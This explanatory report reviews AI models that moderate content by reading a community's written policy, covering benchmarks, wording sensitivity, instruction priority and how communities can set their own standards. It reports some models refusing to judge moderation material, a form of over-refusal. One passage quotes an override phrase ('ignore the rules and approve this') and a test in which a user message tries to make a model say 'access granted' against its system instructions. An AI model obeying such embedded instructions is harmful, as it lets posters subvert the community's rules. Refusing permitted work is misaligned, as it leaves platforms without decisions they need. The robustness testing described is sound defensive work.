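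OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and fits on a single H100 data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to TechInformed, so it can run on a well-equipped home computer. Both handle only text. OpenAI doesn't offer them through its own paid service, so users have to run them on machines they control.

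OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of a test in which each model judged a text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy.

| Size | gpt-oss, before fine-tuning | gpt-oss-safeguard, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller | 32.1% | 43.6% |

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its general gpt-oss models, which raised their scores by 11 to 14 percentage points. Safety Reasoner did best, at 52.2%, while gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model, scored 43.2%. The scores look low partly because a model must get every policy right for its answer to count. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). OpenAI did not publish the number of policies, so these scores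 can't be converted into per-policy accuracy.

Outside researchers found that models were less accurate when a policy had more rules, including exceptions and conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, asking them to list every rule the chatbot had broken. With about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard produced exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases. When exceptions and conditions brought the policy to about 29 rules, the figure fell to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a much more capable general model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

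The larger gpt-oss-safeguard seems able to apply many of the rules individually but not to combine them. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already set out, its score on the harder policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This matters for a policy like Mastodon's, which tells moderators to consider context when marginalised people express frustration. Judging each rule separately would help, but it would take 29 queries per post for a policy with 29 rules.

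OpenAI acknowledges two limits to this approach. Reasoning about safety takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can also still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

To save computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner reads. A platform that copied this design would again depend partly on the norms a classifier learned in training. If the classifier passes on only 70% of the posts that break a community's rule, rewording the policy can't raise overall recall above 70%.

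### Llama Guard and the models of 2026

Meta's Llama Guard also takes a list of harm categories as input, but Meta trained it on a fixed list. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama Guard 4 could apply Bluesky's policy instead. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, its F1 score was 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Only about 27 of the posts broke the rules, so these scores are imprecise, but Llama Guard also did worse than the general model on the study's other sets of posts. Training on one set of norms apparently made it harder to get the model to apply another.

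One remedy is to train a model on policies that contradict one another. For *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then made stricter and looser versions. The same post could violate one version but not another, so the model could not succeed by learning a single idea of what is offensive. The resulting nine-billion-parameter model scored 91% for hate speech on the developers' own test, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. Both scored 84% on an outside dataset.

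The method still relies partly on other people's judgment. A tool powered by GPT-4 produced most of the training labels, and people reviewed mainly the cases where it gave different answers under two wordings of a policy. If the tool gave the same wrong answer under both wordings, the error could enter the training data. The policies also avoided questions of truth and of the author's intentions, so they don't cover most disputes about political misinformation.

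Several more policy-reading models appeared in 2026. *SingGuard* (2026) and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) extend the idea to images, which may be acceptable under one rule and banned under another. Others are designed for speed. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a model that returns a verdict and the numbers of the broken rules but no written reasoning. It runs about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in words. The model in *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) first selects the relevant branch of an editable tree of policies, then judges under that branch. It cut the average time for reviewing an AI agent's task from 4.80 seconds to 1.33. If it selects the wrong branch, it reaches its verdict without applying the community's rule.

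A model designed to accept any policy may still apply one badly. Majumdar and colleagues found that one such model, Shieldstral, flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts when given Bluesky's policy. Human reviewers flagged 2.7% of them, and the corresponding general model flagged about 10%.

### One post under three rules

Suppose a policy-reading model has to judge the post "Anyone who votes for that party is a sheep".

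| Rule | Verdict | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No hate against protected groups | Leave up | Nothing, if the rule lists the groups and parties aren't among them |
| No insults aimed at any party's voters | Remove | Only the knowledge that "sheep" is an insult here |
| Be respectful | Unclear | Its own standard of respect |

The first rule gives a clear verdict because lists of protected groups usually leave out voters. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of hate for its moderation service, which names characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political affiliation. The second rule gives the opposite verdict, but someone who disliked either rule could still predict the result.

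A model told to "be respectful" could reasonably remove the post as name-calling or leave it up as an ordinary complaint about voters. The community hasn't chosen between these readings, so the decision depends on what the model learned in training. Chakrabarti and colleagues point to the same problem with a ban on "offensive content about protected groups", which lets a model fall back on general cultural associations. They recommend listing the groups and defining the banned acts.

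A vague rule can also hide a political double standard. If a model treated "sheep" as banter when aimed at one party's voters and as abuse when aimed at the other's, neither decision would clearly violate "be respectful". Under the second rule, leaving up either insult would clearly be a mistake.

Majumdar and colleagues gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the full policy for Bluesky's "rude" label and tested them on real posts. Gemma labelled some posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. Gemma more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited its exceptions. When two of the researchers independently chose the better decision in these cases, they agreed only 40% of the time, so a platform could not easily tell which model had made the mistake.

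A more detailed policy can move a model away from its own default. In the same study, adding detailed rules to short definitions of each label roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought their flag rates closer to the human reviewers' rates. So the models had applied a stricter standard than the reviewers when given only the short definitions. This is weaker evidence about political insults, because the detailed rules came from Hive, which handles Bluesky's labels for sexual images, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the "rude" label, and their detailed rules aren't public.

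A policy writer can look for vague passages using Chakrabarti and colleagues' method. They had a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both versions, and examined those whose labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the labels closely matched. "Be respectful" might well fail this test, since "be polite" and "treat people with dignity" could lead to different verdicts on the sheep post. Passing would be less informative, because a model could apply the same built-in norm to both wordings and give consistent verdicts that the community never intended.

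### Changes in wording

Even a clear rule can produce different verdicts when its wording or formatting changes. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Spotify researchers, tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled as acceptable or as belonging to a category such as hate or self-harm. The paper compared versions of the policy written in several styles but intended to mean the same thing. A version organised with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest.

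Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they gave different verdicts on some requests. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would not notice that it was now blocking different people.

A badly phrased sentence in a policy prompt can affect every verdict, whereas a classifier trained on thousands of labels can average out one rater's misunderstanding of the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* also warns that writers may start to prefer rules that a model handles easily over rules that suit the people they govern. The technology would then influence the norm before any post reaches the model. This is an argument about incentives, which the playlist experiment did not test.

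The order of the rules can matter too. Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in a policy and checked whether four small models still reached the same verdicts. On average, the verdicts stayed the same in 66% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The accuracy of DynaGuard, a model built to accept custom policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. A version of Qwen that reasoned step by step was the most consistent, and its accuracy barely changed.

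These experiments show that wording can make moderation unstable. Neither experiment sorted the changed verdicts by the politics of the speaker or the target, so they don't show whether the changes favored one political side.

### Instructions that outrank the policy

A model in a working product may receive instructions besides the policy and the post. A fuller version of the function is

g(developer's instructions, policy, post) → verdict and reasons

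Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call these layers a "prompt stack" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. When instructions in different layers conflict, the model is supposed to put those of the company that developed it first, then those of the business that builds a product with it, then the user's. If a developer's hidden instruction told the model to treat all attacks on political groups as hate, a community with a narrower rule might see the sheep post disappear and be unable to find out why.

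The ranking is also useful because a post could itself contain an instruction such as "ignore the rules and approve this." OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to put system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in the system message. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they came from. The test used chat, so the rates may differ when a model judges posts.

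Who controls the top layer of instructions depends on where the model runs. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can write all the instructions. A company that sells access to a closed model may add confidential ones, which is why Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested only models they could run themselves. A platform that runs the model for its communities can also add instructions without showing them to those communities.

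The priority ranking of instructions is well documented, but its effect on political moderation has not been measured. OpenAI's tests measure whether low-priority text can override higher-priority instructions, not how often a developer's instruction displaces a community's policy in a moderation decision. Neumann and colleagues make a conceptual argument without an experiment.

Developers can also influence the policy without overriding it. OpenAI offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence and harmful body ideals. Anyone can edit them, but a small community without an experienced policy writer may adopt them unchanged.

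### Habits from training

A model may keep following the norms it learned in training even when nothing in its instructions supports them. Barreto and colleagues tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first asked each model to remove or allow 500 posts without giving it any criteria. Then they gave it a permissive policy, which banned only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics, and separately a strict one, which banned all slurs and offensive language. They measured

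override success = verdicts that changed / verdicts that conflicted with the new policy

For hate speech, the permissive policy changed 51% of Llama's conflicting verdicts and 73% of Mistral's. The strict policy changed 48% and 58%.

These figures probably overstate the models' resistance. The researchers counted every post that a model had removed by default as a conflict with the permissive policy, even though that policy bans some of the same posts. Llama had removed 373 posts by default and still removed about 183 of them (49%) under the permissive policy. The sample included 150 posts labelled as hate speech. If all 150 were among the 183 and broke the permissive policy, Llama wrongly removed only 33 of the other 223 posts, or 15%. The true rate of resistance could therefore be between about 15% and 49%.

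The same problem affects a result about fine-tuning. Llama may have followed the strict policy better after Barreto and colleagues trained it on 1,500 examples of that policy, even though its override success fell from 48% to 21%. The trained model changed at least 75% of its earlier "allow" verdicts on hateful or offensive posts. It changed only 5% of them on posts that were neither, but the strict policy presumably allows those posts anyway.

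In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should have. It changed in 82% of cases for the Qwen model that reasoned step by step, 64% for the same model without that reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard. But when the researchers deleted the whole policy, the models mostly answered "safe". A fixed moral standard can't fully explain that pattern. The mere presence of a list of rules may have made the models more likely to find a violation.

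A model's explanation can change while its decision stays the same. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered. Giving those systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. An explanation that quotes a community's rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule determined the decision.

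Some models refuse to judge certain material. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, compared with 0.5% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 0.2% for Grok 4.3. The researchers left refusals out of the accuracy scores, but a platform still has to decide what to do with those posts. If it removes them, it is enforcing the developer's view of which subjects are off limits.

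The ten topics in that test included discrimination and sexual content but not party politics. Barreto and colleagues tested hate speech and medical misinformation, but they also did not compare left and right. To test political reluctance directly, researchers could give one model two policies, "remove insults aimed at Democrats" and "remove insults aimed at Republicans", and run both on matched posts. If the model followed one policy more reliably than the other, it would still be applying part of its earlier political standard despite the new rules.

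## How well models apply a community's own rules

A model given a community's rules can still decide differently from the community's moderators. Reddit is a good place to check this because the volunteers who run its subreddits set their own rules and often explain in public which rule a comment broke. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turns those explanations into a test with 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. The model gets the subreddit's description and full list of rules, then has to name the rule a comment breaks or answer "no rules broken".

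### Naming the broken rule

The researchers paired each violation with another comment from the same discussion, one that no moderator had replied to, and treated that second comment as compliant. A model that always answers "no rules broken" therefore scores 50%. The table gives results for the 2,834 test pairs when models could also see the discussion, the original post and its images.

| | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments left alone | Accuracy |
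|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rules broken" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6% | 72.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

The extra context hardly helped GPT-5.2, which scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and the rules. Its lead of under eight points over a moderator that never acts makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, since such a moderator catches no violations. If violations count double, GPT-5.2 scores 52.6% and the moderator that never acts scores 33.3%.

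GPT-5.2 also flagged 27% of compliant comments, which is the bigger practical problem. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Reddit's moderators typically act on only about 5% of comments. At that rate, 1,000 comments would include 50 violations. If GPT-5.2 made errors as often as it did on the benchmark, it would name the right rule for 21 of them and wrongly flag 259 compliant comments. Even if it also flagged the other 29 violations under the wrong rule, only 16% of the comments it flagged would have broken any rule. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary comments, because the benchmark's compliant comments came from the same discussions as the violations.

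Results varied a lot by type of rule. The margins of error below are approximate, calculated from the number of test comments.

| Type of rule | Test pairs | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility | 467 | 69% | ±3 |
| Self-promotion | 385 | 63% | ±3 |
| No politics | 83 | 54% | ±8 |
| Hate speech | 72 | 53% | ±8 |
| Evidence required | 46 | 47% | ±10 |
| Relevance | 33 | 44% | ±12 |
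| Low effort | 21 | 43% | ±15 |

Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models handle universal rules better than local ones. GPT-5.2 clearly did better on civility and self-promotion rules, which are the most common on Reddit. But the samples for relevance and low-effort rules are so small that neither score is reliably below 50%. Across all types of rule, the correlation between how common a rule was and how accurately models applied it was weak (0.11 to 0.40), and statistically significant for only one model. GPT-5.2 also scored only 53% on hate speech rules, even though nearly everyone bans hate speech, perhaps because it sometimes chose a civility rule instead.

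In one of the paper's examples of that kind of mistake, a user of r/santamonica, a forum for the Californian city, told another user during a 2020 argument about a hotel, "You must work for Dell." The comment also accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel and called him "a right wing a-hole". It broke the forum's rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2 instead chose a separate rule that requires respect for other users, and cited the insult.

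But the commenter was insulting Dell, and the rule protects other users of the forum. GPT-5.2 reacted to a familiar kind of rudeness and missed the accusation, which this forum's own rules prohibit. Either rule would have justified removing the comment, but a model that looks for rude language might have left up a comment that said only "You must work for Dell".

### Where the right answers come from

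Kachwala and colleagues had to infer the correct answers from about nine million comments by moderators. They used software to compare the wording of each comment with the subreddit's current rules and kept the comments that clearly matched one rule. A language model then checked that the moderator was enforcing the rule and not just discussing it. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the resulting labels and found 96 correct. They could read the moderator's explanation, which the models being tested could not, so this result doesn't measure how well people would do on the same test.

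The moderators made their decisions and wrote their comments before March 2023, but the rules date from November 2025. If a subreddit banned memes in 2024, a model that flagged a meme from 2020 would be correctly applying the rules it was given, but the benchmark would count its answer as wrong.

Some "compliant" comments may also be violations that nobody dealt with. No moderator had replied to them, but moderators may not have read them all. The researchers also preferred comments with low vote scores, which may have made overlooked violations more likely. If one compliant comment in ten really broke a rule, a perfect model would still score 95%, so mislabeling at that rate can't explain a score of 58%. But if GPT-5.2 had flagged all of those overlooked violations, its actual false positive rate would be about 19% instead of 27%.

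The benchmark also leaves out moderators who remove comments without explanation, which they often do for serious offences.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 subreddits, many of them political, that publish their moderation logs. About one action in seven belonged to a case in which moderators had made conflicting decisions. The researchers gave six language models each subreddit's rules and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. Disagreement among moderators made the task harder, but the models did poorly even without it. The best model had an F1 score of about 0.61 when moderators had not disagreed and 0.51 when they had, on a sample where random guessing would score about 0.5.

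### Adding past decisions

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so its score may understate what current models can do. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) report the newest PluRule results in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability without writing any text. Along with the rules, they gave the models the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decisions on them.

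| What Jev received | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments left alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 36.9% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Rules and past cases | 43.9% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| Past cases only | 26.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |

Past cases raised Jev's accuracy by 4.4 points when it also had the rules. Laya gained only about one point from past cases. The last row has the highest accuracy, but it is misleading because Jev could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the five cases, so it left most comments alone and missed more violations.

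Past cases helped more where there were more decisions to draw on. In the six largest subreddits, they raised Jev's accuracy from 56.1% to 67.5%. The benefit also seems to depend on finding a case about the same rule. For unusual rules that fitted none of the benchmark's categories, the five cases included one about the right rule 63% of the time, and accuracy rose by nine points. For relevance rules, they included one only 9% of the time, and accuracy rose by less than two points.

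Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on sentences that illustrate 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. With the written policy alone, the model was right 29% of the time. With five labelled examples and no policy, it was right 53% of the time, even though the researchers had replaced the policy names with meaningless codes. In that test, examples helped the model more than the policy did, although sentences collected to illustrate the same policy may be unusually similar.

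Examples don't always help so much. Majumdar and colleagues tested newer general models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, on Bluesky's platform-wide policy. Gemini 3.5 did best on random posts, with an F1 score of 0.60 when given the full written policy and 0.59 when given examples instead. The examples probably did no better than the policy because the researchers had labelled the posts themselves by applying it, so the examples contained little of the unwritten practice that a subreddit's past decisions may contain.

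Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, has tested a system that relies on past cases entirely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises a new post and picks out the phrases that might matter.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases.
3. Each case that is similar enough casts one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.
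4. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

The company changes its standard by relabeling old cases instead of rewriting a policy. The main test used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which got a new label when the policy changed. In the best categories, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1%. The test used the company's standard, but a community could keep its own library of cases in the same way.

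### What the written rules leave out

*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) documents rules on Reddit that range from legalistic bans on posting personal information to "don't be a dick". When three people sorted a sample of rules into categories, their agreement was only 0.65 after correcting for chance. A model applying such a rule needs information about how the moderators interpret it.

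Kim and colleagues measured how much the written rules help models tell comments that moderators had removed from comments that had stayed up. Moderators of 97 subreddits had made the removals in 2016 and 2017.

| Model | What it had to go on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The comment | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | The comment and the subreddit's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT | The comment and the subreddit's rules | 0.68 |
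| BERT, a small language model | Training on many subreddits' decisions | 0.73 |
| BERT | Training on that subreddit's decisions | 0.81 |

Giving ChatGPT the subreddit's name helped a lot, and adding the rules didn't help further. The comparison is biased against the rules, though, because the prompt with the name asked whether moderators would delete the comment, which is closer to what the researchers were measuring. The prompt with the rules asked whether the rules prohibited the comment. The rules also came from Reddit's current listings, so some were probably newer than the moderators' decisions.

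In r/fantasyfootball, giving ChatGPT the forum's rules raised its score from 0.32 to 0.48, but the local BERT model still scored much higher, at 0.82. One of the forum's rules bans threads about a user's own team. The phrases that best predicted removal there included "thinking about starting", which people presumably write when they want advice on which players to pick. Past decisions show what violations of that rule usually look like, which its text does not describe.

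To find unwritten criteria of this kind, Kim and colleagues trained a model that splits each comment into two parts and scores them separately:

P(removed) = softmax(score of part 1 + score of part 2)

Softmax turns the combined scores into a probability. Because the model learns to score fragments, the researchers could give it a single word or phrase and see how strongly that text predicted removal in each subreddit. "Trump" scored 1.00 in r/Games, a forum about video games, but 0.58 in r/politics. "Russian" averaged 0.56 across subreddits but scored 0.96 in r/politics, because users there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. That is much the same offence as calling someone a paid shill in r/santamonica. In r/Games, moderators had often removed criticism of games companies, though the usual rules about civility or low-quality comments don't obviously forbid it.

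### Small models trained on moderators' decisions

A small model can serve more than one community. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained BERT-based models, called ModQ, that take a comment and all of a community's rules as input. One version scores every rule against the comment and picks the highest-scoring one. During training, they shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, so that the model had to use the list it was given instead of memorising it.

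Part of ModQ's data came from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit that publishes its moderation logs. The logs include each community's description at the time of a removal, so ModQ learned from the rules in force at the time and avoided PluRule's problem with dates. On Lemmy, the version that scores each rule had an F1 score of about 0.87 for separating removed comments from safe ones. The researchers could train this version on a consumer graphics card.

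That score doesn't mean that ModQ is better than GPT-5.2. ModQ had trained on decisions from the same communities, and the safe comments in its test were picked at random rather than from the same argument as a violation. Even a program that only counted words scored 0.76 at recognising safe comments on Lemmy. ModQ's scores for types of rule also count broad categories such as "harassment", whereas PluRule requires the exact rule.

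To test ModQ on rules it had not trained on, Samory and colleagues held back 20 communities and, separately, 20 rules. Accuracy fell in both tests, but ModQ still did better than two earlier systems in most categories, which is encouraging for new communities with no record of decisions. However, a held-back rule was new only for its own community. The training data probably included other communities' versions of common rules such as "be civil", so the test doesn't show that ModQ could apply a very unusual rule, like the one about paid shills.

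Models trained on past decisions can also learn to flag a topic instead of the behavior that moderators removed. Moderators often remove complaints about moderators, so Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude generate 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. A classifier for r/politics could similarly learn to flag any mention of Russians, including ordinary comments about foreign policy.

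Logs may also contain a bot's mistakes. Alipour and colleagues found that a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics had removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the filter looked for the letters "tren". In 87% of the disputed cases they studied, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. A community that trains a model on its logs should therefore use the final decisions.

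Many communities have too few moderation decisions to train a model on. The subreddits that Kim and colleagues studied had a median of about 18,000 training comments. PluRule's training set has 9,155 violations from 861 subreddits, or about 11 per subreddit. That may be enough for a few past cases in a prompt, but it's very little for training a separate model.

### Recognising what a community values

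Communities also have norms about what they want to see more of. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise comments that a community likes, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half were from the top 5% by votes in their subreddit and half from the bottom 70%. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a popular comment above an unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5.

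The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. Given the same information, two small models trained on the subreddits' comments scored 0.70 and 0.71. A version of BERT trained separately for each subreddit scored 0.74.

BERT scored 0.73 when the researchers trained it on all 15 subreddits together, only 0.01 less than when they trained it on each subreddit separately. For a simpler statistical model, separate training added 0.04. Training on Reddit votes clearly helped, but most of the gap between 0.62 and 0.74 did not come from learning about one community, so the case for a separate model in every community is weaker than that gap suggests.

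With simple prompts, language models missed more than 80% of the popular comments. They often rejected jokes, short replies and casual swearing, apparently because they rated effortful, polite comments higher. But the models were asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, and half of the test comments were in that group. Taken literally, the question would rarely get a yes, so its wording probably explains part of the miss rate. Other prompts cut the miss rate by nearly 30 points. The votes date from 2016 and 2017, and the prompted models are now old too.

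Votes are an imperfect measure of a community's values because they also depend on timing and on what is already popular. In a political forum, they may reward agreement more than quality. Models did best on the political subreddits, possibly because the majority's preferred opinions are easy to learn. A system that promoted comments expressing those opinions would be applying the community's standard, and would disadvantage people with minority views.

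### The norms a model falls back on

A model that has mainly learned widely shared norms will tend to enforce them even when a community gives it a different rule. Average scores can hide this. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 70% of violations were of widely recognised kinds, such as incivility, hate speech and spam. If a model caught 90% of those but only 20% of violations of the local rules that set a community apart, its overall recall would still be 69%.

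The evidence that models substitute other norms for a community's own rules is suggestive but not conclusive. GPT-5.2's accuracy on local rules doesn't show what it chose when it was wrong, and it could have missed a violation without applying any other norm. The r/santamonica comment is a clear case, but it is only one example. A better test would count how often models choose a civility rule when moderators cited a different rule.

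None of these studies compares left-wing and right-wing communities, so they don't show which side would lose more control over its standards. Communities with unusual norms are probably most at risk, whatever their politics. A forum that encourages insults, such as r/RoastMe, could lose comments its members want. GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on "no politics" rules, so a forum that bans politics might keep polite political arguments.

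Past decisions can correct this, but a model learns from them what the moderators did, not what the rules require or what the members want. If the moderators favoured their own political side, as many did on local subreddits, the model could learn that bias along with the local rules, and the written policy would not reveal it.

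## What a community needs to set its own standard

A community has to decide who speaks for it before it gives a model any rules or past decisions to apply. It then needs rules with examples, past cases that several members have labelled, a decision about which errors matter most, and a trial on old posts. After launch, it needs logs, appeals and a new test whenever the model changes.

### Agreeing on rules and cases

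Moderators set a subreddit's rules (Reddit, 2024). They may consult other members, but those members have no formal vote. A forum that does hold a vote must decide how to count it. Suppose 70% of members lean left and 30% lean right, and that 80% of the left and 15% of the right support a new ban. The ban passes with just over 60% of the vote if the forum requires only an overall majority, but fails if it requires a majority on each side.

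X's Community Notes algorithm works roughly like the stricter vote, since it also requires agreement from both camps. A forum could use similar software to adopt rules. But this would give the smaller side a veto, which favours existing rules, so a forum that started with strict rules would keep them.

Examples are most useful for borderline cases. The r/santamonica forum, which bans calling people paid shills, could list "You must work for Dell" as a violation and "Does anyone here work at the hotel?" as acceptable. A forum that bans personal attacks should say whether "Anyone who votes for that party is a sheep" counts as one.

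Several members should label the same past cases, partly because anyone can misread a comment. If each member matches the community's considered view 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three matches it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. This calculation fails when members disagree about the rule itself, because the vote then depends on who took part. If the community keeps every individual label, it can see which cases divide it politically. But five people who each label 300 comments, at 30 seconds per comment, spend a total of 12.5 hours.

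The community should also keep some cases out of the prompt and use them only for testing, because a correct answer on an example the model has seen is poor evidence of how it will judge new comments.

### Which mistakes to accept

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day and 2% of them break its rules. Its model has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

- Violations flagged: 200 × 0.8 = 160
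- Innocent comments flagged: 9,800 × 0.02 = 196
- All flags: 160 + 196 = 356
- Precision: 160/356 = 45%

Innocent comments outnumber violations by 49 to one, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though the model wrongly flags only one innocent comment in 50. The assumed error rate is also optimistic compared with GPT-5.2's 27% on the PluRule benchmark.

If the model removes everything it flags, the forum loses 196 innocent comments a day, or more than 70,000 a year. If moderators review the flagged comments instead, they have 356 to check each day, which takes about three hours at 30 seconds each. Reading all 10,000 would take them 83 hours.

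A forum can also combine automatic removal with human review. Suppose that at a higher threshold the model catches only half of the violations but wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent comments. The forum could automatically remove the comments flagged at that threshold and queue those flagged only at the lower threshold for human review.

| Arrangement | Removed automatically | Innocent comments among them | Sent to moderators | Review time |
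|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every flagged comment | 356 | 196 | 0 | None |
| Review every flagged comment | 0 | 0 | 356 | 3 hours |
| Remove the clearest, review the rest | 110 | 10 | 246 | 2 hours |

The model misses 40 violations under all three arrangements, so the forum still needs users to report them.

The right choice depends on how bad the community thinks it is to leave up a violation compared with deleting an innocent comment. Removing all 356 comments is better than removing none only if leaving up a violation is more than about 1.2 times as bad (196 innocent comments divided by 160 violations). A support group for abuse victims might think it is, while a debating forum might not.

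A queue prevents wrongful removals only if moderators judge the flagged comments themselves. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) cites Wharton research in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. If moderators approved 80% of flags whether or not the flags were right, they would still delete 157 innocent comments a day. Moderators who know their forum may well be more sceptical, but a community can check by slipping some comments it has already judged innocent into the queue.

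Milder penalties make mistakes less harmful. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter to rate the fairness of invented moderation decisions. For posts that were abusive but legal, the average rating was about 4.2 out of 5 for a warning and 3.7 for a permanent ban. The posts also differed between scenarios, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

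### Trials, logs and repeated tests

A trial on old posts can badly overstate a model's precision. To get enough violations, a community will usually collect a test set in which perhaps half of the comments break a rule. A model with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.02 has a precision of 98% on that set, but only 45% on a live forum where 2% of comments are violations. The community should therefore measure recall and the false positive rate in the trial, then calculate precision using the live forum's share of violations.

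A trial can also be too small. A random sample of 500 comments from this forum would contain about ten violations, too few to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 60%, because the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points. The community would need about 100 violations, or 5,000 random comments, to reduce the margin to eight points. Taking violations from the removal log is quicker, but the log omits violations that moderators never noticed.

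A moderation service can miss many violations. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* compared the official service's labels with the researchers' own judgments. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, which gives a recall of only 22%. This estimate is rough because few of the random posts were harmful, and Bluesky's moderators might have judged some of them differently. Still, a community that checked only the labelled posts would have thought the service was doing well.

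For each decision, logs should record the wording of the rule at the time, the model's version and score, and any later decision by a person. Without the old wording, nobody can tell whether a past removal was a mistake or followed a rule that has since changed. Appeals reveal some wrongful removals but almost no missed violations, because people rarely object when their own posts stay up. Moderators therefore also need to read a random sample of the comments the model allowed.

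The community needs to test the model again whenever it changes, even if the new version is equally accurate overall. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 356 comments a day, but only 300 of these are the same. Then 112 comments a day get a different verdict, with 56 newly flagged and 56 no longer flagged. Members would experience this as a change in the rules, although nobody had edited them.

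### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit now offers some of these tools to its volunteer moderators through Rules Hub. Moderators write the rules, and a language model judges whether a post or comment goes against a rule's "intent", whereas Reddit's older tool, Automod, usually looks for specific words or patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reported that moderators from more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub over several months. That figure doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, and the testers may not have been typical moderators, since they included members of Reddit's Mod Council Network.

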